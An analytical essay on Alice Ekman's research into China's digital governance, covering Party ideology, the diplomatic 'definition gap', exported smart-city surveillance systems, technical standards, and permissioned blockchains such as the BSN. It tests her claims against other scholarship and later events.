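# Alice Ekman on China's digital governance and technology standards

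## Who Alice Ekman is and why she puts ideology first

Alice Ekman is a French political scientist who studies China's foreign policy and the digital technologies that Chinese companies and officials promote abroad. She argues that the Chinese Communist Party ("the Party") shapes technology to suit one-party rule, tests it at home, and then offers it to other countries along with its own vocabulary, norms and technical standards. Her main cases are smart cities, which use sensors, networks and data analysis to run services such as transport and policing; blockchain (a shared digital ledger) and the digital yuan (the digital currency of China's central bank); and Beijing's search for allies at the United Nations.

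Ekman's reading of these cases rests on her view that Xi Jinping, who has led the Party since November 2012, takes Marxism seriously. She holds that observers who look only at China's economy misread what its government does.

### Career

Ekman took a master's degree in international relations, economics and anthropology at the London School of Economics, and a doctorate at Sciences Po in Paris on how China practises diplomacy. She worked as a research officer at the French embassy in China, was a visiting scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing and, according to Ifri's profile *Alice Ekman*, regularly did fieldwork in China and East Asia. She speaks Mandarin. Her doctoral subject is relevant to her later work, because much of her evidence there comes from watching how Chinese officials draft, repeat and negotiate phrases.

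She then headed China research at the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), a think tank in Paris. In September 2019 she moved to the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS). The EUISS profile *Alice Ekman* lists her as senior analyst in charge of Asia, as does the Groupe d'études géopolitiques profile *Alice Ekman*. Neither profile is dated, and the newest publication on the EUISS list is from March 2023, so it is unclear from these sources whether she still held the post in late 2026.

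Ekman's papers are not EU policy, though a reader could easily take them for it because EUISS is an agency of the European Union. The institute prints a disclaimer in its publications that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of the Union. The disclaimer appears, for example, in Florence Gaub's *What If ... Not?* (2022), a collection with a chapter by Ekman on China and Russia.

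### *Rouge vif*

Ekman set out her view of the Party in *Rouge vif: L'idéal communiste chinois* ("Bright Red: China's Communist Ideal"), published in French in February 2020. She argues that China never gave up its communist identity and that Xi has strengthened it. She wrote the book to counter the common view that China has been communist in name only since the market reforms of 1978.

Ekman's method is to read what Xi tells his own officials. Many of his speeches and texts exist only in Chinese. Party leaders do not want foreigners to read everything, and even China scholars found the most ideological texts repetitive and dull. Ekman treats them as the most important documents. She also drew on more than 400 interviews with Party cadres, diplomats, company representatives, researchers and students, according to the summary of the 2021 paperback of *Rouge vif*. The interviews matter because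 speeches show what cadres must study and repeat, which may differ from what anyone believes.

The Italian sociologist Massimo Introvigne reviewed the book in *Bitter Winter*, a campaigning magazine critical of Beijing. He admires the book and raises no objections, so his review is more useful for learning what it contains than for judging its argument. By his account, Ekman rests her thesis on ten facts. A few concern how the Party sees itself. Its leaders never disowned the communist label after 1978, they describe the present as "socialism", the long preparatory stage before communism, and Maoist symbols persist in songs, flags and buildings. Most of the others concern organisation. The Party runs political and social life on a Leninist model, places cells inside private companies (including the Chinese branches of foreign ones), requires self-criticism, and supervises schools, universities,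 the arts and religion. Its propaganda follows Soviet and Maoist patterns, which Xi has extended to the internet, and universities had to supply quotas of people towards a force of 10.5 million online "volunteers". The fact that most directly concerns technology is that the Party manages daily life, for which Xi has facial recognition and vast databases that Mao never had.

On the economy, Xi compares Deng Xiaoping's market reforms with Lenin's New Economic Policy of 1921, a temporary use of capitalism by a poor country. If he means it, private companies are a tool the Party may one day discard. This is the weakest part of the book's case, at least as Introvigne retells it. Introvigne writes that all statistics show the private sector shrinking under Xi, yet several companies that Ekman follows in her work on technology, such as Huawei and the drone maker DJI, are private and became world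 leaders in the same years.

Ekman later made the argument more briefly on a podcast of the French business magazine *Challenges*. "We are witnessing an ideological renewal, but also a strengthening of political control," she said, according to EUISS. She thinks economic indicators are not enough because political logic remains decisive.

Evidence for the tightening also exists outside Ekman's work. Soon after taking power, Xi had the Party's Central Committee adopt Document No. 9, also known as the "seven prohibitions". According to La Vie des idées (2025), it barred official publications from mentioning civil society, press freedom, judicial independence, citizens' rights, universal values and the Party's historical errors. But according to the same account, the purpose was to silence critics who threatened the Party's power, a motive any ruling party could have, Marxist or not. Ideology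 and holding power are also hard to separate as motives in *Rouge vif*, which describes Party leaders spending long hours on why the Soviet Union collapsed and Xi partly blaming Soviet leaders who criticised Stalin.

### From ideology to technology

Ekman stated the link to technology most directly in her article *Les smart cities* (2020), published in Ifri's journal *Politique étrangère* seven months after the book. Its opening paragraph contains the reasoning.

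1. The Party still sees itself as Marxist. This is the premise that *Rouge vif* defends at length.
2. Xi, who presents himself as a great Marxist thinker, judges that the time has come to renovate socialism by building the most modern tools into its practical application.
3. Technology is therefore an ideological, political and economic priority at once. Chinese leaders see it as indispensable to social control, to keeping the Party in power, to moving Chinese industry up to more valuable products, and to consolidating China's status as a power.

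The first premise is well supported as a description of how the Party talks and organises itself. The second has less support. Ekman gives no footnote for it, and her only example is Xi's promotion of a "social credit" system that scores individuals, which she expected to go national by the end of 2020. It did not develop that way. Vincent Brussee, in *Social Credit: The Warring States of China's Emerging Data Empire* (2023), describes a patchwork of blacklists, company records and local trials, much of it low-tech, with no single national score for citizens.

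The four purposes are plausible together. A network of street cameras can help the police, give a Chinese manufacturer its first big order and later be exported. But almost any technology policy would serve at least one of the four, so finding one that does is weak evidence that ideology came first.

### Growth, nationalism or bureaucracy

Not all scholars start with ideology. The economist Barry Naughton, in *The Rise of China's Industrial Policy, 1978 to 2020* (2021), describes a government that saw a coming technological revolution as its chance to overtake richer economies. Some of Ekman's own material fits this account well. In March 2020 Beijing announced a stimulus plan for "new infrastructure", with money for 5G mobile networks, data centres, artificial intelligence and blockchain, and explicit support for smart cities. Its stimulus after the 2008 financial crisis had gone mostly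 to transport and energy. An attempt to restore growth with better investments could explain that change without reference to Marxism.

Nationalism is another possible explanation. Rush Doshi, in *The Long Game* (2021), treats the Party as a nationalist movement, organised on Leninist lines, that aims to restore China to its rightful place in the world. The political scientist Andrew Nathan titled his essay in East Asia Forum Quarterly's *China's influence* (2017) "Self-interest shapes policies for the international order". Ekman does not exclude such motives, since national power is one of the four she lists. Xi's best-known slogan, the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", also refers to a nation rather than a class.

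Another view is that Chinese policy results largely from rivalry among ministries, provinces and companies. Brussee's patchwork is one example, and Ekman gives another. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese authorities used several smartphone apps with the same functions and coordinated them badly. Some private companies tried to resist giving personal data to the government because it hurt their business. Central pressure then reduced the duplication. A strict ideological plan would not have produced this confusion, though the way it ended shows that the central government can impose its will when it wants to.

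We can tell these readings apart only in cases where they predict different behaviour. If control costs money, a government that puts growth first would relax it, while one that puts Party control first would accept the expense. If a technology brings national prestige but escapes supervision, a nationalist would back it but a Leninist would not. One such case is Beijing's preference for blockchains whose owner decides who may take part, which supports Ekman's reading. If bureaucratic rivalry is the explanation, local projects should remain incompatible with one another for years, even after the centre has issued clear instructions.

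The influence of Marxism itself is much harder to isolate. Governments with no Marxist doctrine want similar tools. Huawei, for example, has helped Saudi Arabia's interior ministry to monitor the pilgrimage to Mecca since 2016. Evidence for the influence of doctrine would be an internal document that justifies a particular technical choice on Marxist grounds and that officials then follow even to their disadvantage. The article contains no such document. Most of the ten facts in *Rouge vif* concern Leninism, meaning the Party's insistence on leading every organisation in the country, more than Marx's theory of history. Her account of technology needs only the Leninist part, which she documents best.

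### The definition gap

If the Party has its own idea of politics, it will also have its own meanings for political words. Ekman made this point in 2017, before she turned to smart cities, in *China and the “Definition Gap”*, published by The Asan Forum. Mao's diplomats called for struggle against "US imperialism and its lackeys", whereas Xi speaks abroad of economic globalisation, connectivity and the rule of law, with Western public relations firms advising on what foreign audiences like to hear. Chinese and Western leaders now use more of the same words, but Ekman argues that the meanings have moved further apart. She calls this difference the "definition gap". By "rule of law", for instance, Chinese leaders mean a "socialist rule of law" under the leadership of the Party.

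Her fullest example is "corruption". China hosted the G20 summit in Hangzhou in September 2016 and pushed for agreements against corruption. On his way there, the French president, François Hollande, said that fighting tax evasion and corruption would be a priority. He was using the word as most Europeans would, for bribery and stolen public money. For Xi it was also tied to a campaign inside the Party which, as Introvigne reports from *Rouge vif*, targeted ideological laxity as much as bribes. The campaign's foreign arm, "Fox Hunt", tracks down fugitives abroad. The summit endorsed principles on cooperation over "Persons Sought for Corruption and Asset Recovery", and Xi said afterwards that corrupt officials would have "no place to hide" in G20 countries.

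Ekman argues that governments that had signed up to fight bribery had in this way supported a political campaign. China then sought extradition treaties with democratic countries, and Chinese police worked covertly abroad, including in France, to press people into returning.

Diplomats have always used vague words to reach agreement, and Ekman sees no harm in it when both sides know what they are doing, but she complains that one side often does not. Small foreign ministries have few China specialists, and those who notice the problem rarely get the attention of the politicians who sign the agreements. Polish diplomats and researchers seemed better prepared to her because they had lived with Soviet-style propaganda.

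It is difficult to say how many signatories in Hangzhou really misunderstood. Ekman writes that "not all" of them were fully aware of the Chinese meaning, but she does not name any who were deceived, and Hollande's remark shows only that he had other priorities. The title of the principles also stated that they were about wanted persons. Her point is stronger on the question of who would count as corrupt, which the title left open.

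Others have noticed the same thing. Balazs Ujvari (2017) wrote about "conceptual gaps" between the EU and China in April of that year, some months before Ekman's article. Tim Rühlig, writing for Ifri (2020), observed that many Europeans had long expected the Chinese understanding of democracy, human rights and the rule of law to eventually converge with their own. Liselotte Odgaard (2020), in *The Many Sides of Multilateralism*, found that Brussels and Beijing both declare support for multilateralism but base it on sharply contrasting ideas. Ekman adds the claim that Beijing gains from the confusion, and warns that Chinese meanings could become the usual ones in developing countries, where China trains officials and funds media. At the UN, the dispute extends to the meaning of "human rights".

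She recommends that diplomats ask for draft communiqués early, read them closely and have the key terms defined. She also says democracies should first agree among themselves on what words such as "internet" mean, which she thinks would cause less argument than appeals to "common values". She returned to the subject in January 2020 in "What if... we avoided wordplay with China?", a chapter in EUISS's *What If... ?*, a collection of fourteen desirable futures for 2024 with recommendations on how to reach them.

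### Definitions and technical standards

The word "internet" connects Ekman's analysis of diplomacy to technology. China's cyberspace strategy of March 2017 makes state sovereignty a basic principle, and Ekman infers that Beijing uses "internet" to mean something that governments administer. She also sees the contest over words as part of a larger ambition to set norms and standards. Her evidence is a speech Xi gave in May 2017 at a forum on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and cooperation agreements abroad. He called for promoting standards and rules for "connectivity", a term broad enough to include transport, energy, telecommunications, big data and tourism.

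A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together or meet a common requirement. For example, standards let a phone from one company connect to a mobile network built by another. States, national bodies or companies agree on these specifications in organisations called standards bodies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications, and its members are governments. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards organisations. 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards organisations, produces the specifications for mobile networks, including 5G, and company engineers do most of the drafting.

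A standard is harder to reverse than a definition in a communiqué. Diplomats can contest the wording again at the next summit, but a city that has bought cameras, software and network equipment to one specification has to pay to replace them if it wants to switch.

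## China's smart cities as an exported model of urban government

Smart cities use much of the equipment that technical standards govern, from cameras and sensors to mobile networks and data centres. Ekman (2019), in *China's Smart Cities*, therefore treated them as an area of rivalry between states as well as a market. She did the research at Ifri, which published it in December 2019. Ifri's partner for the study was Capgemini, a technology consultancy with a commercial interest in smart cities, though the study carries the usual notice that the opinions are the author's alone.

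### Security first

China's government made smart cities a national priority in 2012. The housing ministry issued a list of pilot cities in 2013, and local governments had to carry out the plans. In France and Germany, by contrast, mayors and councils initiate such projects. By January 2019, Chinese state media counted more than 500 smart cities "ready or under construction". The consultancy Deloitte counted 90 in Europe.

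Ekman warns that the Chinese figures are hard to verify. One government research institute reported 542 pilots by 2016 but only about 400 cities with actual development in 2018. According to Jens Kastner, writing for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, more than 500 cities submitted proposals and the government designated 90 as pilots. The often-cited figure of 500 may reflect local officials' enthusiasm more than the number of working systems.

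In Ekman's view, security sets the Chinese model apart. Officials first spoke of the "safe city" and later of the "smart city" or "smart-safe city". They use "security" broadly, to cover fires and traffic accidents as well as crime, terrorism and threats to "social stability". Norinco, a Chinese arms manufacturer, sells a "Safe and Smart City" alongside its military equipment.

The other distinctive feature is that the police can connect the data to named people. Ekman's best example is a database that a security lapse left open on the internet in 2019. The system recorded whether a passer-by was smiling, had a beard or wore sunglasses, and labelled people by ethnicity, such as Han Chinese or Uyghur. It also compared faces with a police watchlist, which sometimes gave the person's name, identity number and the reason for the listing. Anyone with access could work out where a person had been,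 when and for how long. Elsewhere, the company Number 1 Community offers residents gates that open when they recognise a face, and shares the photographs with the police. At some large crossroads, police show the faces, names and identity numbers of jaywalkers on outdoor screens.

Ekman contrasts this with Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a district with sensors for traffic, weather and waste. Residents objected so strongly that the company had to show that it would anonymise the data from the start and tell people how it used them. The project was one of several that sponsors later cancelled, according to the French urban think tank La Fabrique de la Cité. In France, Ekman writes, a 1978 data protection law ruled out facial recognition in smart cities and allowed operators to use only anonymised data. But French officials and companies wanted some of the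 same things. Ekman describes fifteen companies, led by the defence group Thales, developing "safe city" products in Nice, and a French platform with money from the public investment bank.

Security may also be less dominant in China than she suggests. Arcesati (2022), in *China's rise in digital governance*, a primer from the Berlin think tank MERICS, cites a Chinese survey that put total investment in smart city projects at 2.4 trillion yuan (about €334 billion) in 2020, with health and education accounting for the largest part. Although "smart city" is a loose label in such surveys, Ekman's description seems to fit the products that companies advertise and the powers the police acquire better than it fits the budget as a whole. Police use is still growing. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Hong Kong was adding artificial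 intelligence to its camera network to monitor crowds, read licence plates and track suspects.

### How well it works in China

Ekman cautions that many of the surveillance tools existed only in pilot areas and did not always work smoothly. Coverage was dense in some places and thin in others, and bureaucratic obstacles seemed to be holding back a uniform national network. The police app used in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, needed a lot of manual input from officers. She adds that the government sometimes overstates what its surveillance can do. Officials called Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, a model "in the history of human development" when construction had barely begun.

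Later work mostly confirms these caveats. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020. It found that surveillance purchases reached the smallest villages, on a scale unlike anything in other countries, but that coordination was "partial at best" and it was uncertain how well the equipment worked.

*Urban AI in China* (Marvin, While and colleagues, 2022) compares two cities where the model should be most advanced. Shanghai's government set up a 100 billion yuan fund for artificial intelligence and opened 40 settings, including schools, hospitals, metros and car parks, where companies could test products. It attached no clear public purpose to the tests. In one, bins sorted rubbish automatically and driverless vehicles took it away; in others, cameras scanned metro stations for suspects. Hangzhou had far less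 state support. The technology company Alibaba and the city government started its "City Brain" in 2016 to ease traffic jams in one district, and it then spread to fire services, policing, health care and tourism. The city fell from 5th to 57th place in a ranking of China's most congested cities, though the data came from a mapping company that Alibaba owns.

Marvin and colleagues conclude that observers tend to overstate central direction, and that neither social control nor profit fully explains China's smart cities. Their fieldwork was small, with one study visit, five interviews and discussions with six experts, but Arcesati's account supports their conclusions. In 2022, ten years after Beijing made smart cities a national goal, a new government plan still prioritised overcoming fragmentation and "data islands". We should expect such fragmentation if rivalry among ministries, provinces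 and companies shapes smart cities as much as ideology does.

Ekman's account has aged worst on social credit. Her 2020 article describes a constantly changing score for individuals and companies. A good score could bring easier loans, while a bad one could mean exclusion from trains or a person's name on a public display. She thought it might become an important component of the Chinese smart city. But Brussee describes a patchwork with no such national score. Travel bans come mainly from the Supreme People's Court's blacklist of people who defy court judgments, and only places such as Rongcheng, in Shandong province, gave residents points. In December 2020 the central government told local authorities to impose penalties only where laws or regulations provided for them. A personal score fed by street cameras would have joined a smart city's separate systems into a single instrument of control.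 Without one, Chinese cities have intrusive police systems and useful administrative ones, often badly connected.

### How the model travels

Ekman's explanation of the exports begins with the state. Beijing has made smart cities a priority at home and abroad, so it can support and coordinate its suppliers, both state-owned and private. These suppliers can offer a complete package whose parts work together (interoperability): cameras, a mobile network, cloud storage and software to analyse the data. The Belt and Road Initiative provides a framework for sales, and trade fairs such as the 2019 Smart City Expo in Shanghai attract buyers.

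A foreign city buying a Chinese smart city system is usually in a weaker position than the seller. Ekman describes China's central government dealing with city officials who can compare prices but often have little capacity to judge the risks to national security.

In October 2019 China offered foreign officials a course on "Building Smart Cities under the Belt and Road Initiative", with visits to Chinese cities, and another on telecommunications, with visits to the headquarters of leading companies. According to the 2020 article, the courses increasingly taught political uses of technology alongside technical ones. Officials from 36 countries were trained in guiding public opinion towards "positive energy", a euphemism for censorship and propaganda. China also presented its surveillance of Xinjiang as a model for fighting terrorism. Ekman read the course descriptions before the October sessions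 took place, so they are good evidence of what China wanted to teach, but not of what the trainees did after they went home.

A city's services have to exchange data, so each new system must work with those already in place. Ekman infers that this lock-in creates a lasting first-mover advantage, because the city will probably return to its first supplier or to a compatible company from the same country. Chinese-built ports, roads and railways nearby can strengthen a city's tie to Chinese suppliers, as in Djibouti.

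Financing gets little attention in this account and probably deserves more. Arcesati's examples from 2020 and 2021 include an €85 million loan from China's Exim Bank to Burkina Faso for optical fibre and a Huawei smart city system with about 900 cameras, and an €88 million loan from the China Development Bank for traffic monitoring in Ghana's capital. A government short of cash may choose the supplier that comes with a loan, whatever it thinks of the technology. Gifts can have a similar effect. According to the 2020 article, during the pandemic Huawei gave videoconferencing equipment to Kenya's government and the camera maker Dahua gave temperature-measuring cameras to Lebanon's health ministry.

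Research on Chinese cities casts doubt on the first step in Ekman's mechanism. If Beijing still struggles to connect systems at home, its companies are unlikely to deliver an integrated package abroad. By 2022, City Brain, the best-known Chinese platform of this kind, had only one user outside China, Kuala Lumpur, according to Marvin and colleagues. Many of the exports Ekman lists are single systems for a particular ministry.

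### The contracts abroad

Huawei is the main exporter in Ekman's account. Its smart city technology spread from 20 countries to 40 between 2014 and 2017, and by the end of 2019 the company had signed 73 agreements in 52 countries. Both sets of figures are based on Huawei's own publications. Arcesati cites a US congressional commission that counted 398 cases of Chinese companies exporting smart city technology. These totals don't show how many systems were running or how well they worked.

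Ekman reports a $1 billion surveillance deal with Huawei in Uzbekistan in April 2019, citing an article in The Diplomat by Yau Tsz Yan (2019), a researcher in Bishkek. In another article, first published by Eurasianet, Yau writes that two other Chinese companies, CITIC and COSTAR, were carrying out the project with Huawei's equipment, and that the investors had committed $300 million to the first stage, a sum that "could grow to $1 billion". China-US Focus also gives the $300 million figure. The $1 billion was therefore a possible total, though the project did go ahead. At the end of 2023 the Uzbek news site Daryo (2023) described Huawei as involved in building a system that recognised faces and licence plates.

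Ekman relies on Huawei's website for Kenya and Zambia. Since 2014, the company has supplied the police in and around Nairobi with a system that joins video surveillance, emergency calls and maps. In Zambia, it built the national data centre that the government uses and was extending the broadband network. This is the seller's advertising, so it establishes little more than that the equipment exists. Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin, whose brief *Watching Huawei's Safe Cities* (2019) is Ekman's source for the 73 agreements, found that Kenyan police statistics did not support the fall in crime that Huawei advertised.

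The buyers in all three countries were national governments or police forces rather than inexperienced city halls dealing with Beijing, although a national ministry can lack expertise too. A ministry may also have its own reasons to buy, such as revenue. In Dushanbe, the capital of Tajikistan, a Huawei system bought for $22 million in 2013 brought in about $14 million in traffic fines in one year, according to Yau. Projects can also fall behind schedule after the contract is signed. A similar $20 million project in Khujand, another Tajik city, was still unfinished after its planned launch date of April 2025, Asia-Plus reported.

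Ekman gives Kyrgyzstan as a counterexample. She writes that its government turned down a $60 million "safe cities" project from Huawei in March 2018, and that in September it chose a Russian company, Vega, to monitor traffic. Yau, however, writes in Eurasianet that Huawei had reached a tentative agreement that "fell through for unknown reasons", which leaves unclear whether the government rejected the project.

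Kyrgyzstan still adopted Chinese surveillance technology. On 31 October 2019, weeks before Ifri published the study, the Kyrgyz president opened a police centre in Bishkek to run a network of facial recognition cameras. A Chinese state company, CEIEC, supplied the centre and paid at least part of the cost, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). Vega then lost the second stage of the Safe City project to another Chinese company, Shenzhen Sunwin. 24.kg's *Safe City* reported that Sunwin's bid was about 45% lower and that the committee rejected Vega's because it lacked certificates about tax and social fund debts.

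So Kyrgyzstan is a poor example of resistance to Chinese suppliers but a useful test of lock-in. Vega had the first-mover advantage, yet a competitor from another country won the next contract. Lock-in may grow with the size of a network, since a few dozen traffic cameras are cheaper to replace than thousands. In September 2026 the Kyrgyz interior minister said that the country had more than 10,000 cameras and would have 20,000 by the end of the year, according to Haberler's *Kırgızistan İçişleri Bakanı, kameraları yıl sonuna kadar 20 bine çıkaracak* (2026).

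### Two kinds of city or several

When Ekman wrote the 2019 study, the United States had begun to cut Chinese companies off from American technology. By the end of October 2019, more than 200 Chinese companies and organisations were on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to them. They included Huawei, the camera maker Hikvision and the facial recognition company Megvii.

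Ekman expected the restrictions to hurt Chinese companies at first. Huawei's phones lost Google's services and with them much of their appeal outside China. Skynet, China's national camera network, depended on American and European components that were becoming scarce. In the longer run, she thought the restrictions would help Chinese companies, because they would spend more on research, with state support, and learn to do without foreign parts. Eventually China could offer a smart city package with nothing Western in it. The world would then have two types of smart city, with different infrastructure, norms and standards, that could barely connect with each other. She called this the "bipolarization of urbanization".

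Huawei's later history fits the first half of the forecast well. Its revenue fell by almost 29% in 2021. By 2024 revenue had nearly returned to its 2020 peak, and the company was selling phones with its own operating system and advanced processors made in China.

The split into two incompatible types is more doubtful. Ekman infers technical incompatibility from political exclusion, but a government can ban equipment that is compatible with its networks. Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia all build 5G networks to the same 3GPP specifications, so Australia's ban on Huawei's 5G equipment did not create a second standard. Incompatibility is more likely in operating systems and in the software that analyses a city's data, where each company can keep its own design. Supply chains could therefore separate to a large extent while technical standards remain common.

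Ekman returned to the question in May 2020 in "Towards urban decoupling?", a brief written with Cristina de Esperanza Picardo. Its main point, according to the summary on EUISS's profile *Cristina de Esperanza Picardo*, is that the pandemic had significantly accelerated China's progress in building smart and safe cities, and that China had stepped up their promotion, donation and export. Four months later, in the *Politique étrangère* article, Ekman no longer predicted two types. She expected "varied models", each with its own group of companies and increasingly incompatible products and norms. She did not explain the change, but the new prediction fits her evidence better. The 2019 study had already described national programmes in Singapore, Japan and South Korea, and Kyrgyzstan was combining Russian and Chinese systems.

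### Europe between the models

In 2019 Ekman found Europe divided. Governments differed in how they judged the security risk, in their relations with China and in how much Huawei equipment they already used. Most European cities had not involved Huawei in smart city projects, but Valletta, Monaco and Duisburg had begun projects with the company. Outside the EU, Belgrade was building a camera network with Huawei's help.

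She saw two sources of European strength. One was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, which obliges foreign suppliers to adapt their products. The other was "strategic autonomy", the aim of EU institutions and several member states to develop key technologies in Europe and depend less on China and the United States. A 2022 Ifri study looked for a European model along similar lines, one that rejected both Chinese state surveillance and the commercial use of personal data in some North American cities.

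The GDPR is a weaker defence against the "safe city" than this suggests, because it does not cover police work, which falls under a separate EU directive. But Ekman may have underestimated the appeal of European law. She thought Central Asia and sub-Saharan Africa were unlikely to follow a similar path, yet Kenya adopted a data protection act in November 2019 and Zambia did so in 2021. Tajikistan and Turkmenistan had already passed new rules, though The Diplomat noted that enforcement was poor.

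The EU has since acted more directly on both suppliers and facial recognition. In January 2020 it agreed on a "toolbox" of 5G security measures, which advised member states to restrict high-risk suppliers but left the decision to them, so the division Ekman described continued. In June 2023 the European Commission said that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other suppliers. Germany agreed with its operators in 2024 to remove both companies' components from core networks by the end of 2026. In January 2026 the Commission proposed requiring mobile operators to phase out key components from suppliers the EU designates as high-risk. The proposal would need the consent of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

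Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, except to find missing persons and victims of abduction, prevent an imminent attack or locate suspects in serious crimes. Each use needs a basis in national law and authorisation from a court or independent authority. Police may still use facial recognition to search recorded footage under certain conditions. These limits govern how a city uses its system, whether the cameras are French or Chinese. The rules on high-risk vendors cover who supplies it.

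Neither set of rules gives governments in Africa or Central Asia an alternative to buy. Arcesati argues that regulatory power alone is not enough and advises the EU to link its digital policy more clearly to Global Gateway, its programme for financing infrastructure abroad, and to work with Japan and the United States. She believes Chinese projects that bring growth and sustainable development do not conflict with European interests, but warns that Chinese technology in government services increases the risks to data.

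## Blockchain, the digital yuan and the contest over standards

In 2019 Shanghai made blockchain part of its smart city programme to help manage and store data from the city's sensors. In *China's Blockchain and Cryptocurrency Ambitions*, Ekman (2021) describes how Beijing reshaped the technology to suit one-party rule and began to promote its own version abroad. The EUISS brief contains her fullest discussion of standards.

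### Open and permissioned blockchains

A blockchain is a ledger of which many computers, called nodes, each keep an identical copy. The nodes add new entries in batches, called blocks, and each block contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match and the other nodes reject the change. In an open (or permissionless) blockchain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, anyone can run a node and no single company can delete an entry. In a permissioned blockchain, an owner decides who may take part and sets the rules.

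Chinese internet users used an open blockchain to evade censorship in April 2018. Censors had blocked a letter by Yue Xin, a former student of Peking University, about the university's efforts to hide sexual misconduct. An anonymous user then copied the letter into the data attached to an Ethereum transaction, which cost a few cents. The story comes from the scholar Nir Kshetri's article *Chinese internet users turn to the blockchain to fight against government censorship* (Route Fifty, 2019), on which Ekman relies heavily. In January 2019 China's internet regulator issued rules that require blockchain users to register with their real names and an identity card or mobile phone number. Providers must keep records, give the police access and quickly remove illegal content. Kshetri found the removal requirement puzzling, since data on a blockchain is supposed to be permanent.

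Permissioned systems make such removal possible. Ekman writes that operators of the kind of blockchain China promotes can roll back data, reverse transactions and, in extreme situations, shut the system down. Kshetri's article only partly supports this, because it attributes these features to a proposal by Yao Qian, a former head of the central bank's digital currency institute. Better evidence comes from the Blockchain-based Service Network (BSN), which offers developers cheap infrastructure for blockchain applications. According to DigiChina (2021), a government think tank leads the association that governs the BSN, and its other main backers are the state-owned operator China Mobile, the payments firm China UnionPay and a start-up, Red Date Technology. "If they do something wrong we can delete the whole chain," Red Date's chief executive, Yifan He, said in an interview that Cryptonewz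 (2021) reproduced.

Western companies such as IBM also build permissioned blockchains, because few businesses want outsiders to read their accounts. In China, however, the rules leave developers little choice. Ekman reports that the BSN acknowledged in its white paper that regulations made permissionless systems difficult to operate there.

Beijing also gave up an industry when it banned cryptocurrencies in 2021. In April 2020, Chinese mining pools, whose computers confirm Bitcoin transactions in return for new coins, held more than 60% of the world's mining capacity. The ban fits Ekman's view that Beijing puts political control before growth, although the authorities also wanted to prevent financial losses and save electricity.

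### Twelve of twenty-one nodes

Ekman's main example of state influence over a blockchain is EOS, a public network that started in June 2018. Token holders elect 21 "block producers", the only nodes that confirm transactions and approve changes to the system. Twelve were in China, which she says makes it easier for the government to control them.

EOS Network's *Consensus Protocol* sets the threshold for confirming a block at two-thirds of the producers plus one, or 15 of the 21. The twelve Chinese producers were three short of approving anything alone, but they could block any decision because the nine others could not reach 15 either. Seven producers are enough to block a decision, since only 14 remain, so Beijing would have kept a veto even if five of the twelve had ignored its orders.

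A veto is useful to a censor but clumsy, because each block builds on the one before it. Producers who refuse to confirm a block containing a banned letter also hold up every block after it. Reversing a transaction would require at least three producers outside China to cooperate. EOS producers did this to fight email fraud, freezing accounts and reversing transactions they had already confirmed.

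The count of twelve could also change, because voting is continuous and producers can enter or leave the top 21 at almost any time. CoinDesk's *Everyone's Worst Fears About EOS Are Proving True* reports this and says that a majority of producers still gave locations in China in September 2019. Kshetri published the figure in February 2019, but Ekman uses the present tense for it in July 2021.

Her statement that the government "highly favoured" EOS seems to rest on a ranking of public blockchains that a research institute under China's industry ministry began in May 2018. CoinDesk's *China's Crypto Ratings Index Puts EOS in Top Slot, Drops Bitcoin* reported that EOS came first in the second list, and *EOS Dominates China's 34 Blockchain Project Ranking List* (Shome 2018) reported that by December it had come first seven times in a row. The institute said that it generally ranked chains highly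 for performance and for supporting many kinds of application. It is unlikely to have been rewarding obedience, since Ethereum, the network used to get Yue Xin's letter past the censors, came second in both lists. The ranking shows that a state institute thought well of EOS as technology, which is much less than official favour.

### From domestic tests to international rules

China's path to influencing international blockchain rules begins with running many different trials. Courts and police forces stored evidence on blockchains, the army tested tokens as rewards for soldiers, and officials gathered evidence against people who had defamed revolutionary "martyrs" online. Early in the pandemic, more than 20 blockchain applications appeared within two weeks. Ekman argues that a country that tests everything at once learns faster than countries still discussing possible uses. She doesn't say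 how many trials worked, and some were small. For example, a trade finance platform with 38 participating banks received $4.7 million from the central government for three years.

In October 2019 Xi told the Politburo that China should step up research on blockchain standards to increase its "rule-making power in the global arena". Ekman lists several ways China has pursued this. It announced 3,547 blockchain patents in the first half of 2019, more than half of the world's total. It led an international research group, created in 2018, on standards for blockchain and the Internet of Things. It also put blockchain on the agenda of meetings with Central and Eastern European governments, and the Blockchain-based Service Network (BSN) opened nodes abroad.

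Xi's speech is good evidence of intention, but the patents are weaker evidence of influence. A patent gives its owner power over a standard only if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention, and a count does not show how many patents meet that condition. Leading one research group is also a modest position. An Australian secretariat has run ISO's main blockchain committee since ISO created it in 2016.

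The BSN is the most ambitious part of the plan. Fanusie (2021) testified that its executive director wanted China to pursue young technologies that no country dominated yet, because they offered the greatest first-mover advantage. Other countries could build on the BSN's infrastructure, with a consortium of Chinese companies and a state agency in charge at the top. But in 2021 the network had more than 100 nodes in China and only eight abroad. Ekman thought it unlikely to appeal everywhere, partly because one partner was China Mobile, which the United States had shut out of its market on security grounds. She expected more interest in parts of South-East Asia, Africa, Latin America and the EU's neighbourhood.

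### The BSN, the digital yuan and mBridge by 2026

By early 2025 the BSN had nodes in more than 20 countries, according to CSIS's *China's Blockchain Playbook*, which warns that they could tie other governments to Chinese norms. But a node is a data centre that gives access to the network, so counting nodes does not show whether anyone uses them, and CSIS gives no figures for foreign users or applications. In March 2026 Asia Times still named "ecosystem depth" as the first limit of China's permissioned blockchains. Ekman's caution about their appeal has held up better than her warning of a lead that competitors would struggle to overcome.

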